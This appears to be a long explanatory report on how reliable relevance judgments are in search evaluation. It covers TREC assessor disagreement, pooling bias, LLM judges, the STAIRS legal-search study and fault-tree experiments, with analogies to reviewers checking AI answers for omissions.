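A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of judgments needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so an error rate of e multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 for this assessor. A perfect assessor would need to make roughly 200 judgments per system before the 10-point lead is twice its standard error, and this assessor would need to make about 550. If the assessor is wrong 40% of the time, the multiplier rises to 25, and at 50% the verdicts contain no information.

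Real assessors don't make both kinds of error equally often. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates the rates for the TREC-4 documents, treating the question author's verdicts as correct. One of the additional assessors rejected 49% of the documents the author had accepted (*b*), but accepted only 5% of those the author had rejected (*a*). With these error rates, the measured precision is p(1 − a − b) + a, and the same two systems would score about 0.33 and 0.28. Their scores and the gap between them would be roughly halved, but the systems would still be in the right order. Detecting the gap would take about 800 judgments per system, four times as many as with a perfect assessor.

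So disagreement that looks disastrous document by document can be affordable in a comparison.

Some features of search make the order of systems even more stable. *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), a class blog on which students discussed the paper, quotes Voorhees's reasons. Assessors mostly disagree about borderline documents, and systems tend to rank these below the documents that everyone accepts. Average precision depends heavily on the top of the list, where assessors disagree less. A set of judgments that gives one system a relatively high score also usually does so for the others, so an assessor's overall leniency has little effect on the comparison.

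### When the order changes

The calculation assumed that the assessor makes the same errors on both systems' documents. Suppose instead that the weaker system's documents are better written, so the assessor wrongly accepts 30% of its irrelevant documents and wrongly rejects only 10% of its relevant ones. The assessor is still wrong about 20% of that system's documents overall, but the weaker system now scores 0.60 and beats the better one, which still scores 0.56. Collecting more judgments only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

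Real errors aren't fully independent of the systems, because assessors are more likely to overturn a "relevant" verdict when the systems ranked the document low. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* simulated new assessors in two ways. Documents judged relevant either all had the same chance of losing that verdict, or had a chance that depended on how highly the systems had ranked them. The second simulation predicted the systems' scores much better, but the order of the systems was less stable. Some of that instability may come from how the simulation combined the systems' rankings.

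The ranking of systems is also less stable when people do much of the searching, as in TREC's exercise on mock lawsuits. Oard and colleagues (2008), cited in the same paper, found that correcting the assessors' errors there changed the teams' relative scores a lot. Each team interprets the request in its own way. A team that interprets it as the assessor does will score well, and the assessor's errors will favour that team because both make the same mistakes.

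Lenient assessors seem to disrupt the order of systems more than strict ones do. In simulations by Carterette and Soboroff (2010), the order stayed stable with strict assessors but not with lenient ones. One likely reason is that most documents in a test collection are irrelevant, so even a low rate of wrong acceptances adds many wrong documents to the answer key. For example, one TREC-4 assessor accepted only 5% of the documents that the topic's author had rejected, yet these made up more than half of the documents the assessor accepted. Lay reviewers tend to accept more than experts do, so there is reason to be cautious about their judgments.

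A comparison also needs many questions, not just many documents. An assessor who misreads a question will make the same mistake on document after document, so judging more documents for that question doesn't cancel the error. *26-Sep Voorhees* highlights an extreme case in the TREC-4 data. The assessor who wrote Topic 219 judged 133 documents relevant. A second assessor rejected 78 of them, and a third rejected all 133 and accepted one different document. A comparison of systems on Topic 219 alone would depend entirely on who judged it, but this disagreement has little effect on an average over 48 questions.

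Burgin (1992) found the same contrast using Shaw and colleagues' four sets of judgments on cystic fibrosis documents. According to Saracevic, Burgin found no noticeable differences in the average performance of six document representations over 100 queries, but many on individual queries. Scores are especially unstable for questions with few relevant documents. If only one document is relevant, moving it from first place to second halves a system's average precision. For TREC-6, Voorhees left out questions with fewer than five relevant documents.

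Finally, the order of the systems can change if assessors apply a different standard. In a later study, Voorhees (2001) had assessors mark documents for 50 questions as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant, and found that the systems best at finding highly relevant documents were not the ones best at finding relevant documents in general. This doesn't seem to contradict the earlier result, although Saracevic thinks it does. The earlier study changed who was judging, while this one changed what counted as a success, and some systems really are better at one task than the other. People reviewing an AI system must similarly choose whether to count every relevant fact or only those that could change the answer.

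### Harter's objection

In 1996, before Voorhees's results appeared, Harter argued that evaluators had no right to assume that differences between assessors were harmless. Relevance judgments depend on many things about the assessor and the situation, and changing the judgments changes recall and precision. Harter knew of the early experiments but mostly dismissed them for "their lack of involvement with the variables associated with real users" (quoted in Saracevic).

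Saracevic concedes that only seven experiments have tested whether changing the assessors changes how systems rank, but doesn't believe they can be dismissed. In most of them, the order changed little or not at all, which is a good answer to the worry about who does the judging. Voorhees's experiment is much bigger than the ones Harter had seen, and its 100,000 answer keys cover a wide range of possible combinations of assessors.

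The worry about real users is harder to answer with this kind of data, because swapping one assessor for another only reveals errors that the two don't share. Suppose all the assessors judge whether a document is on the subject, while the person with the problem needs a document that helps them decide what to do. The assessors could then all produce the same wrong ranking of systems. High agreement between rankings shows that the choice of assessor matters little, but it can't show that the assessors are measuring the right thing.

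Rankings can agree to some extent even when the judgments contain no information. Soboroff and colleagues (2001), cited in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, assigned relevance to documents at random and obtained a ranking of systems that was moderately correlated with the one from human judgments. A tau of .938 is a much stronger correlation, but not all of that agreement should be credited to the assessors.

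### A test with newer systems

Most of the TREC-4 documents were news articles of several hundred words, assessors judged each document relevant or not relevant, and the questions came with descriptions. Newer test collections often have short passages, several grades of relevance, and only the query to show what the user wanted. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on one of these newer collections, from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. It has 43 questions from the logs of the search engine Bing, and passages of about 30 words. The original assessors had graded each passage as non-relevant, related, highly relevant or perfectly relevant.

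Eight information retrieval academics judged the passages again, two per question. They received every passage that the original assessor had graded above "non-relevant" and a sample of the rest, an average of 1,125 question-passage pairs per person. They knew that someone had already judged the passages but couldn't see the grades.

Agreement among the original assessor and the two new ones was low. Kappa, calculated separately for four groups of questions, ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 on the four grades, and from 0.31 to 0.44 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. The new assessors agreed with each other somewhat more than with the original assessor, perhaps because they worked under the same conditions.

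Even so, the order of the systems stayed largely the same. Mean tau was 0.879 when the researchers compared the official ranking with rankings based only on the new annotators, and 0.897 when they mixed old and new judgments as Voorhees had. This means about 5% to 6% of system pairs changed places. Parry and colleagues give the correlation in Voorhees's experiment as 0.890, but NIST reports a mean of 0.938, so it is hard to say whether rankings have become less stable since then.

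#### Different readings of a query

The annotators also wrote a narrative for each query, describing what they thought the user wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and only needed the specific types linked to cerebral palsy, and so rejected nearly everything. Kappa for the query was 0.06, close to chance.

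But annotators who read a query the same way didn't always agree either. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both thought the user wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, yet kappa was 0.08. They disagreed about the weaker passages, such as those that mentioned the cost of the journey or said only that the airport was near Paris.

Parry and colleagues then tested what happens when annotators share a narrative. They chose three queries, one each with low, middling and high agreement, and two narratives for each query. Half of the annotators judged the passages with one narrative and half with the other. Kappa was higher for the middling-agreement query than for the low-agreement one, by 24% in one group and 46% in the other. From the middling-agreement query to the high-agreement one, kappa fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other.

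The researchers conclude that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but also that the wording of the query is the main source of disagreement. These numbers fit the second conclusion better. All the queries compared had fixed narratives, so the results show that some queries remain harder to agree on even after someone has spelled out what the user wants. They don't measure how much the narrative helped, and three queries would be too few to determine that anyway.

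#### How well people score

The official measure for this collection is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result earns a gain *g* that depends on its grade, and results further down the list count for less:

DCG@10 = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + g₁₀/log₂(11)

A passage counts in full in first place, half in third place, and 29% in tenth place. Dividing the total by the highest total any ordering could achieve gives a score between 0 and 1.

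Parry and colleagues treated the new annotators as if they were a search system. They sorted the passages by the annotators' grades and scored the resulting lists against the original judgments. The lists scored 0.81 using the average of the two annotators' grades, 0.79 using the higher grade, and 0.76 using the lower. People who know the field and have read the passages therefore lose about a fifth of the available score because they disagree with the original assessor.

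The best systems at the time scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored 0.90 would match the original assessor better than other people do. It might have better judgment than those people, or it might only have learned that assessor's habits, and we couldn't tell which from the score. But the systems had caught up with people only at the top of the list. The first 100 places in the annotators' lists contained up to 86% of the relevant passages, compared with 67% for two systems based on language models. That comparison favours the annotators, because they were given the passages instead of having to find them.

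Voorhees proposed a similar ceiling of 65% precision at 65% recall, because that is how well people agree with each other. Cormack and Grossman (2017) dispute this ceiling, pointing out that systems that learn from an assessor's feedback do considerably better than that in legal document review. The two positions are compatible if the ceiling applies only to systems that have never seen the assessor's decisions. A system that has learned from one lawyer's decisions can predict that lawyer's next decision better than a second lawyer could.

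#### Which systems moved

The last condition for a stable order is that nobody has fitted the systems to the assessor. Researchers have used the 2019 collection to test hundreds of systems. They keep the designs that score well and often use the best systems to train smaller models, a technique called distillation. Parry and colleagues suspected that this process had gradually adapted newer systems to the original assessors' preferences. If so, those systems should rank lower when different people judge them.

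The results partly support this. Systems that match keywords mostly kept their places in the ranking. The biggest moves were among systems that use a large language model to reorder search results, or that learned from such a model. Some pairs of one language-model system and one smaller neural system often swapped places under different judgments, even though their scores were far apart. Systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly in the ranking.

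The GPT-4o systems may have dropped for reasons other than adaptation to the assessors. They were more stable when they started from the results of a better search, and the researchers think the drop probably comes from the models' sensitivity to the order in which they receive the passages. RankZephyr, a smaller model distilled from a larger one and trained to be less sensitive to that order, often rose in the ranking under the new judgments. The experiment shows that comparisons involving these systems are less secure than you would expect from the overall tau, but it can't separate adaptation to the assessors from other causes. Training a model directly on a reviewer's verdicts would be a much stronger form of adaptation.

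### A good average doesn't make a single verdict reliable

The verdicts in the TREC-4 experiment were good enough to rank 33 systems, with a tau of .938, even though the question's author disagreed with most of the additional assessors' "relevant" verdicts. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates that when one of the additional assessors judged a document relevant, the question's author agreed only 47% of the time. For the other additional assessor, the figure was 40%.

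A hospital choosing between two chatbots is like someone ranking search systems. It can have reviewers check several hundred answers from each chatbot for missing facts, and the reviewers' errors should mostly cancel out if the reviewers don't favour one chatbot's writing style. A doctor deciding whether a chatbot overlooked something about one patient has only one verdict, so any error in it has nothing to offset it. The doctor could learn from thousands of verdicts about other patients how often such verdicts are wrong, but still wouldn't know whether this one is.

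Reviewers' errors also make fixed standards hard to apply. Suppose a regulator requires that reviewers find the important facts in at least 90% of an AI system's answers. If the reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, even a perfect system will score only 80% and fail. A system that considers the important facts half of the time will still score 50%, so the errors hurt good systems most. The regulator could lower the standard to allow for the errors, but only if it knew the error rate, and measuring that rate would require some verdicts it could trust.

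## What goes wrong when only the information that systems found is judged?

Assessors disagree about documents they have read, but nobody reads most of the documents in a large collection. TREC-8, a test collection from 1999, has 50 questions and about 525,000 documents. According to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022), it was one of the most expensive collections TREC ever built, and its assessors made 86,830 judgments. Those judgments cover 0.3% of the possible question-document pairs, and anyone who scores a search system with the collection counts the rest as not relevant.

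### How pooling works

TREC decides what to judge by pooling, which has four steps:

1. Each team runs its system on every question and submits a ranked list of documents.
2. The organisers take the top *k* documents from each list and merge them, dropping duplicates.
3. An assessor judges every document in the merged set, or pool, without knowing which system found it.
4. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

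For TREC-8, *k* was 100 and the organisers merged 71 lists. Each pool could have held up to 7,100 documents, but the systems found many of the same ones, so the average pool held about 1,740.

Step 4 can underrate systems that arrive later. Suppose a new system returns ten documents. Assessors judged seven of them for the original pool, four as relevant and three as not. Nobody judged the other three, two of which are relevant. The system's precision is therefore measured as 0.4 instead of 0.6. An older system that helped form the pool, with five relevant documents in its top ten, scores 0.5 and appears to be better.

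A researcher using the collection can see that three documents are unjudged, but not whether an assessor would judge them relevant. If *r* of the top *k* documents were judged relevant and *u* are unjudged, the true precision is between *r*/*k* and (*r* + *u*)/*k*, here 0.4 and 0.7.

Pooling can make a new system look less precise than it is, but it tends to overstate recall for every system, because the pool undercounts the relevant documents. If the pool contains 20 relevant documents and a system found 10 of them, its recall appears to be 50%. If another 20 exist that no system found, its recall is really 25%. Overstated recall is the more dangerous error for someone who wants to know whether an AI missed anything.

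### Why early comparisons held up

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested how much this matters by taking a system that had contributed to the pool, deleting from the answer key the relevant documents that only this system had found, and scoring it again. The drop in its score estimates how much lower it would have scored if it had been tested after the pool was judged. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average change was 0.5% on the TREC-5 collection and 2.2% on TREC-3. Replacing the assessors changes scores by about as much, so researchers treated differences of this size as noise.

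Zobel found that pooling still left many relevant documents out of the answer keys, especially for questions that already had many known ones. According to TREC's summary of the study, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across questions. Comparisons between systems were still reliable because every system lost about the same amount, which kept their order the same. The same thing happens when assessors' errors affect all systems equally.

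But the test measures only what one system adds to the others, so if all of them miss the same documents, removing any one system's contributions changes very little and the collection looks fine.

### Crowding in larger collections

Buckley and colleagues found a case where the missing documents were not spread evenly. In 2005, TREC reused 50 old questions with a new collection, AQUAINT, which had about a million news stories, roughly twice as many documents as the old collection. The organisers merged the top 55 documents from each of 50 lists into a pool. They expected the pool to be good because the lists came from unusually varied methods, some involving people.

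The company Sabir Research built the queries for one unusual list from the words most common in documents judged relevant in the old collection, instead of relying on the wording of the question. The list scored only slightly above the median, yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant documents that no other list had contributed. Without those documents in the answer key, its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202, almost a quarter. The next largest drop was 12%, for the best-scoring list, and every other list lost 8% or less.

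To find out what the other systems had missed, the researchers looked at the words in each question's title. On average, a title word appeared in 72% of the known relevant documents in AQUAINT, compared with 59% in the old collection. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 questions. Most search systems sensibly rank documents containing the title words first. But a larger collection has more such documents, and they fill the top 55 places, leaving out relevant documents with other wording. This happened even for questions with few known relevant documents.

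TREC also built two much larger collections, in 2004 and 2005, from a set of 25 million web pages. Title words appeared in about 90% of their known relevant documents, but the leave-out test gave an average change of only 3.9% for the 2005 questions, which seemed acceptable. Most of the systems had searched with the title words alone, so they had probably all missed the same kinds of documents. Assessors also accepted 18% and 23% of the documents in the pools, compared with 5% or 6% in earlier collections. With relevant documents that common in the pools, many more probably lay just below the cut-off. Buckley and colleagues admit that their evidence of bias in these collections is circumstantial.

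This bias can lower a new system's score but not raise it. Published claims that a new method beats TREC's results therefore remain valid, and comparisons among the systems that formed the pool should be fair. The bias hurts new methods that work differently from those systems, such as ones that match concepts instead of words. Their inventors may see no improvement and give up on a good idea.

### Can old collections judge new kinds of system?

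Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin used TREC-8 to test three neural search systems, which compare learned representations of texts and seemed likely to suffer in this way. They also tested two keyword systems and 52 lists from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pools. New assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents in the top 50 places. Only 158 (4%) were relevant, and 18 questions had no new relevant documents. Adding these judgments barely changed the order of the 134 lists, with a Kendall's tau of 0.993 for mean average precision.

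The result is reassuring about TREC-8, but the neural systems were weak. Nobody had adapted them to news articles, and two of the three ranked below a plain keyword search. A better system might find more relevant documents that the pool had missed. Voorhees and colleagues think it unlikely that any system would be scored very unfairly, because that system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many questions. They concede that only judging the entire collection would rule this out.

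Rankings were less stable on individual questions than on average. When assessors found four more relevant documents for a question that had 28, a neural system rose 53 places in that question's ranking, although its score remained very low, rising from 0.002 to 0.019.

The researchers also looked into why TREC-8 had held up so well. Some of the original lists came from people who had searched interactively, rewording their queries and reading the results. These lists alone had contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents. When the researchers removed those documents and rebuilt the pools with the neural systems but without the human searchers, the new pools recovered fewer than 100 of the 1,131.

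Even then, the order of the systems hardly changed (tau was 0.982). The human searchers' lists were so good that they still scored best on the documents they shared with the automatic systems, and the automatic systems had not found the lost documents. An answer key can lose more than a fifth of its relevant documents and still rank systems in almost the same order, so a stable ranking is no evidence that the list of relevant information is complete.

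### The collection with too many relevant documents

TREC-8's success depended on a small collection and a large budget. In 2021, TREC's Deep Learning track expanded its collection of short passages from 8.8 million to 138 million, and its document collection nearly fourfold. The judging budget stayed about the same, according to Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*. Assessors found more than 140 relevant documents per question on average, and the organisers warned participants that many highly ranked results remained unjudged.

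In *Too many Relevants*, Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) conclude that the collection can't be reused for new systems. Recall-based measures are unreliable even for the systems that formed the pool, because too many relevant documents are unknown. Measures that look only at the top few results don't help either, because many systems get the maximum score. In the track's results, one system put a relevant document first for all 57 document-search questions, and several others came close. The usual quality checks also fail because they depend on systems' scores. Parry and colleagues note that NIST now discourages use of the collection.

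The same track shows how gaps in the judgments can affect systems trained on them. Many participants trained their systems on a separate set of labels, in which only documents carried over from the older collection could be marked relevant. Those documents made up 22.5% of the new collection, but about 72% of the top ten results from some systems. Some excess was reasonable, because the older documents had been chosen with similar questions in mind. However, the systems that returned the most old documents did especially well on labels like those used in training, and were not the best by the NIST assessors' judgments. Craswell and colleagues conclude that these systems had learned to prefer old documents.

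### Remedies and their limits

Assessors can't judge enough documents to solve this problem in the 25-million-page collections, where title words were still common at rank 1,000. Move-to-front pooling uses their time more efficiently by choosing the next document from a system that has recently supplied relevant ones. In a trial that Buckley and colleagues report, it found 79% of the relevant documents in a pool while judging only 48% of the irrelevant ones. They estimate that it would let assessors reach about rank 200 with the effort usually needed to reach rank 100.

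More varied systems also help, up to a point. AQUAINT's pool was biased despite its variety, although people might not have noticed the bias without the Sabir list. Narrower questions have fewer relevant documents to find, and the Deep Learning track's organisers tried to reduce the number of relevant documents the following year, as *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) explains. But results from narrow questions may not apply to broad ones.

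Random sampling can cover documents further down the rankings without requiring assessors to judge them all. Suppose assessors judge a random tenth of the 900 documents ranked from 101 to 1,000 and find three relevant ones. The estimate for the whole range is 30, but the true number could plausibly be from under 10 to about 80. Averaging over many questions reduces this uncertainty. TREC tried a version of the method in 2006, and Soboroff (2007) reports that the ranking of systems based on the sample differed somewhat from the ranking based on the pool. A biased pool would be expected to produce such a difference, though sampling error could also produce it.

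Sampling randomly from the entire collection would avoid depending on the systems, but relevant documents are too rare to find efficiently this way. TREC-8 has about 95 known relevant documents per question in a collection of 525,000 documents, so an assessor who read 1,000 random documents for each question would find, on average, one relevant document for every five or six questions.

Researchers can also leave unjudged documents out of the score. In the new system's example, four of the seven judged documents are relevant, which gives 0.57, close to the true 0.6. The scores are close only because two of the three unjudged documents happen to be relevant, whereas in the TREC-8 experiment just 4% of the unjudged documents were. A system that returned one known relevant document and nine unjudged ones would get a perfect score. Measures designed for incomplete judgments, such as bpref, are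 more careful, but they can't correct a biased choice of documents to judge. On the 25-million-page collections, bpref ranked the systems almost exactly as average precision did, so it didn't reveal the bias.

#### Filling the gaps with language models

Recent work mostly tries to fill the gaps with labels from large language models (LLMs), which can cheaply judge every document a new system retrieves. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the top 100 results of 11 search systems on four collections. When they counted the documents found by only one family of systems as irrelevant, 19 pairs of systems switched order, 18 of them on two of the collections. Judging those documents removed all 19 errors, but that seems to follow from the design, since the "correct" order was apparently the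 one given by GPT-4.1's complete labels. Their comparison with human judgments is more informative. GPT-4.1's labels and the human judgments gave the same order for 78% to 91% of pairs. Agreement was lowest on a biomedical collection, the only one for which experts had judged many documents per question.

Adding poor labels for results that people didn't judge can be worse than leaving those results unjudged. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026), people judge the top three results from each system and a small LLM judges the fourth to tenth. The researchers measured how well the labels preserved conclusions about which systems differed significantly, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the 2019 Deep Learning collection, human labels alone scored 0.73. Adding LLM labels raised the score to as much as 0.93 when the LLM saw examples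 of relevant documents, but lowered it to 0.61 when it saw none. On TREC-8, which has much longer documents, human labels alone scored 0.83, and adding labels from an LLM with examples lowered the score to 0.73 at best.

An LLM judge may also favour systems that resemble it. Otero and Parapar cite a list that a team deliberately built by having an LLM reorder the documents as if it were the judge. The list ranked 5th when an LLM judged and 28th when people did.

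Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this circularity in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* by training a separate small model for each question on one assessor's verdicts. With as few as 128 verdicts per question, this method compared systems better than the usual practice of counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. But the researchers chose questions with many relevant documents, and the documents they treated as missing were ones that other TREC systems had found. A classifier trained mostly on documents that contain words from the question's title might not recognise a relevant document that contains none of them.

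Even a perfect judge can't label a document that no system retrieves.

### When the checklist comes from similar models

A reviewer of an AI's work may use a checklist of considerations that a good answer should include. If the items come from what earlier models raised, the checklist is a pool. For example, Wu and colleagues drew their list of medical actions from the suggestions of eight language models.

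Suppose a checklist has ten considerations but omits two other important ones because no earlier model raised them. Model A raises six of the ten, and Model B raises the same six plus the two missing ones. Both score 60% for coverage, although A covered 50% of all twelve considerations and B covered 67%. If the reviewer also penalises irrelevant material, B scores lower than A because two of its eight points aren't on the list.

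This is an inference from retrieval research, and there seems to be no direct test of it on reviewers of AI. The analogy is also imperfect, because a reviewer who reads B's answer can notice the two extra points and add them to the list, whereas a scoring program counts an unjudged document as irrelevant. The risk is greatest when the list is fixed in advance or another model does the marking.

Developers could adapt Zobel's test by removing the items that only one company's models had raised and checking how far those models' scores fell. A large fall would be a warning, but a small one would be ambiguous, as it was for the 25-million-page collections, because models with similar training may overlook the same things. A better check would be a list that experts draw up from the case itself before they see any model's answer. In TREC-8, almost a quarter of the known relevant documents were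 found only by human searchers, and neural systems built two decades later recovered few of them.

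## Can a reviewer tell that something important was left out?

Noticing that a relevant fact is missing is harder than judging whether a given fact is relevant, because the reviewer has to think of the missing fact first. People are much better at recognising things than at recalling them, so someone could judge relevance very well and still be bad at noticing omissions. The best evidence that this happens comes from two lawyers who searched their own case files.

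### A search that seemed complete

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing particular words or combinations of words. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), a look back at the study, explains that a company was using the program to defend a $237 million lawsuit over the construction of the San Francisco area's rapid transit system. The collection it searched held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

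The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned the requests into queries, ran the searches and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyer who made the request rated each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as necessary. Many queries went through ten or more revisions. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning that they judged it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had said they needed at least that many to defend the case.

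Blair and Maron measured the results of 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents a search retrieved were relevant, but the search found only 20% of all the relevant documents. Only one search reached the 75% that the lawyers believed they were getting, and the next best found 50%.

In nine of the 40 searches, every retrieved document was relevant, but those searches found between 2.8% and 18.9% of all the relevant documents. A lawyer reading the results would have seen only useful evidence, and a model trained to select convincing evidence could give a reviewer the same impression.

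The searches did better on the most important documents, but still fell short. The lawyers had wanted all of the vital documents, and *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that the searches found an average of 48% of them, give or take 15 points. That average excludes 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the later checks found any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one vital document that was missed, the average falls to 33%.

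### Why the lawyers didn't notice

The lawyers judged relevance very consistently. Blair and Maron sent them some sets of documents more than once, without telling them, and the lawyers never changed a judgment from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse, although they rated a few documents one grade lower. TREC's assessors contradicted themselves far more often on duplicate documents. The lawyers had the advantage of judging documents for their own requests in their own case.

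The lawyers and paralegals also knew the collection. Over a year, they had picked every document in it from a larger set, so they had seen all the missing documents at least once. According to Blair, they remembered the gist of these documents but not the exact wording or how many there were.

STAIRS could only match words. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with relevant names. Critics of the event called it an accident, but people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a statement that everyone knew why they were there. The search was therefore more likely to find the critics' account, and nothing in the results would have shown this.

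Another request was about "trap correction". Blair and Maron found that some documents called it "wire warp" and others called it the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours searching for documents that used these different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

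None of this explains why the lawyers were so confident. Blair found little evidence that they had confused precision with recall, assuming that a search had found most of the relevant documents because most of the documents it found were relevant. They sometimes asked for more searching when precision was above 75%, even when it was 100%. They also accepted searches whose precision had dropped sharply along the way. Searches they accepted at the first attempt averaged 85% precision, compared with 79% overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

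In his later article, Blair blames what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. Finding a lot of material on a subject, Swanson wrote, "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Fatigue is another possibility, because the lawyers were reading hundreds of documents a day on top of their other cases, and the only way to finish a search was to declare it satisfactory. But the results astonished the lawyers, which suggests they believed what they had signed.

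Searchers also didn't improve with practice between the first and second halves of the test, perhaps because they never found out what they had missed. Blair and Maron had a lawyer repeat five of the searches without a paralegal. The lawyer's average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How the researchers found the missing documents

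Only about 0.25% to 0.50% of the collection was relevant to a typical request. When Blair and Maron drew a random sample from the whole collection, it contained no missed documents, so they sampled where missed documents were likely to be.

Suppose the lawyers were happy with a query that required four words, A, B, C and D. The researchers would look at documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then A, B and D but not C, and so on. Leaving out one, two or three of the words gives 14 sets of documents that don't overlap with each other or with the original results. The researchers also added synonyms. They gave random samples from these sets to the lawyers, who believed they were judging results of their own searches. The researchers then used the share of relevant documents in each sample to estimate the share in the whole set.

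This method ignores relevant documents outside the chosen sets, much as pooling does. Sampling error aside, it can therefore only underestimate how many documents the searches missed, so the true recall was at most 20%. Blair and Maron say they may have found fewer than half of the missing documents. If they found exactly half, the true recall was about 11%.

### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic text search, thought the results were respectable. His paper *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) compares them with a 1960s test of MEDLARS, a medical database whose articles experts had indexed by hand. When users searched narrowly, they got 80% precision and 19% recall, almost the same as the lawyers. Broader searches raised recall to 89%, but precision fell to 20% and users had to look through 500 to 600 articles instead of 40 to 50.

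Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended indexing by hand without testing it. In an evaluation using 44,000 aerospace documents, a computer search of titles and abstracts had found 78% of the relevant documents, while a search of index terms that experts had assigned found 56%.

Blair and Maron published a point-by-point reply in 1990, and Blair's own articles contain much of their defence. Blair argues that earlier tests, including the one of MEDLARS, used unreliable methods to count missed documents. Evaluators who stop looking early find fewer of these documents, which makes recall look too high. He adds that conditions favoured STAIRS, since the searchers knew the documents and IBM used the same people to demonstrate the product to customers. He admits that the study did not measure a system with manual indexing, but doubts that such a system's recall would have been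 much worse than 20%.

Salton was right that the study couldn't show manual indexing to be better, and full-text search has since become standard. But his objection doesn't change the finding that the lawyers had found fewer of the relevant documents than they believed. If 20% recall is normal for a search with high precision, many other satisfied searchers were probably missing just as much.

The study covered only one lawsuit and two lawyers, and modern search systems can match documents that share no words with the query. A new study could test whether people now judge the completeness of their results any better, but the original took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, and Saracevic wrote in 2008 that researchers no longer did this kind of failure analysis.

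### Missing branches in a fault tree

The lawyers had to decide for themselves whether anything was missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein made the task easier by giving people a labelled place for whatever a list had left out.

A fault tree is a diagram that groups the ways something can go wrong. The one in the study covered the reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". People estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

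Other people saw the tree with three of its branches removed. The faults on those branches could still occur, so their share should have moved to "all other problems". The table compares the share people gave to "all other problems" with the share it should have had, based on the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other" should have been | "All other" was |
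|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Non-experts | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 44% | 22% |

Non-experts who saw the full tree assigned 8% to "all other problems". Removing the ignition, the starting system and vandalism from the tree should have raised that figure by 39 points, but raised it by only 6. Mechanics did better, but moved only about two-fifths of the missing share to "all other problems". Asking people directly to think about what the tree left out helped only partly.

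Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches, such as by treating a corroded cable in the starting system as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes (credibility). The results suggested that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity adds to the problem.

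Availability should also affect how people review an AI's work, although that task differs from estimating percentages for a car. An answer that discusses four considerations reminds the reviewer of those four, but not of a fifth that it omits. The mechanics' results suggest that expertise reduces the problem without removing it.

### Measuring omissions by sampling

When an AI system selects from a known body of material, a reviewer can estimate what it missed by sampling what it discarded, rather than having to imagine what might be missing. Lawyers who review documents call this an elusion test. Suppose a system uses 25 relevant records and discards 10,000. The reviewer reads a random 500 of the discarded records and finds that 5 of them, or 1%, are relevant. This implies that the system discarded about 100 relevant records, so it found only 25 of about 125, a recall of about 20%.

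Sampling lets people judge what is in front of them instead of trying to think of what is missing, which they do badly. But the estimate is rough. If a sample of 500 contains 5 relevant records, the system could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 30 to 230, which puts recall between 10% and 45%. That is still precise enough to refute the belief that the system found 75%.

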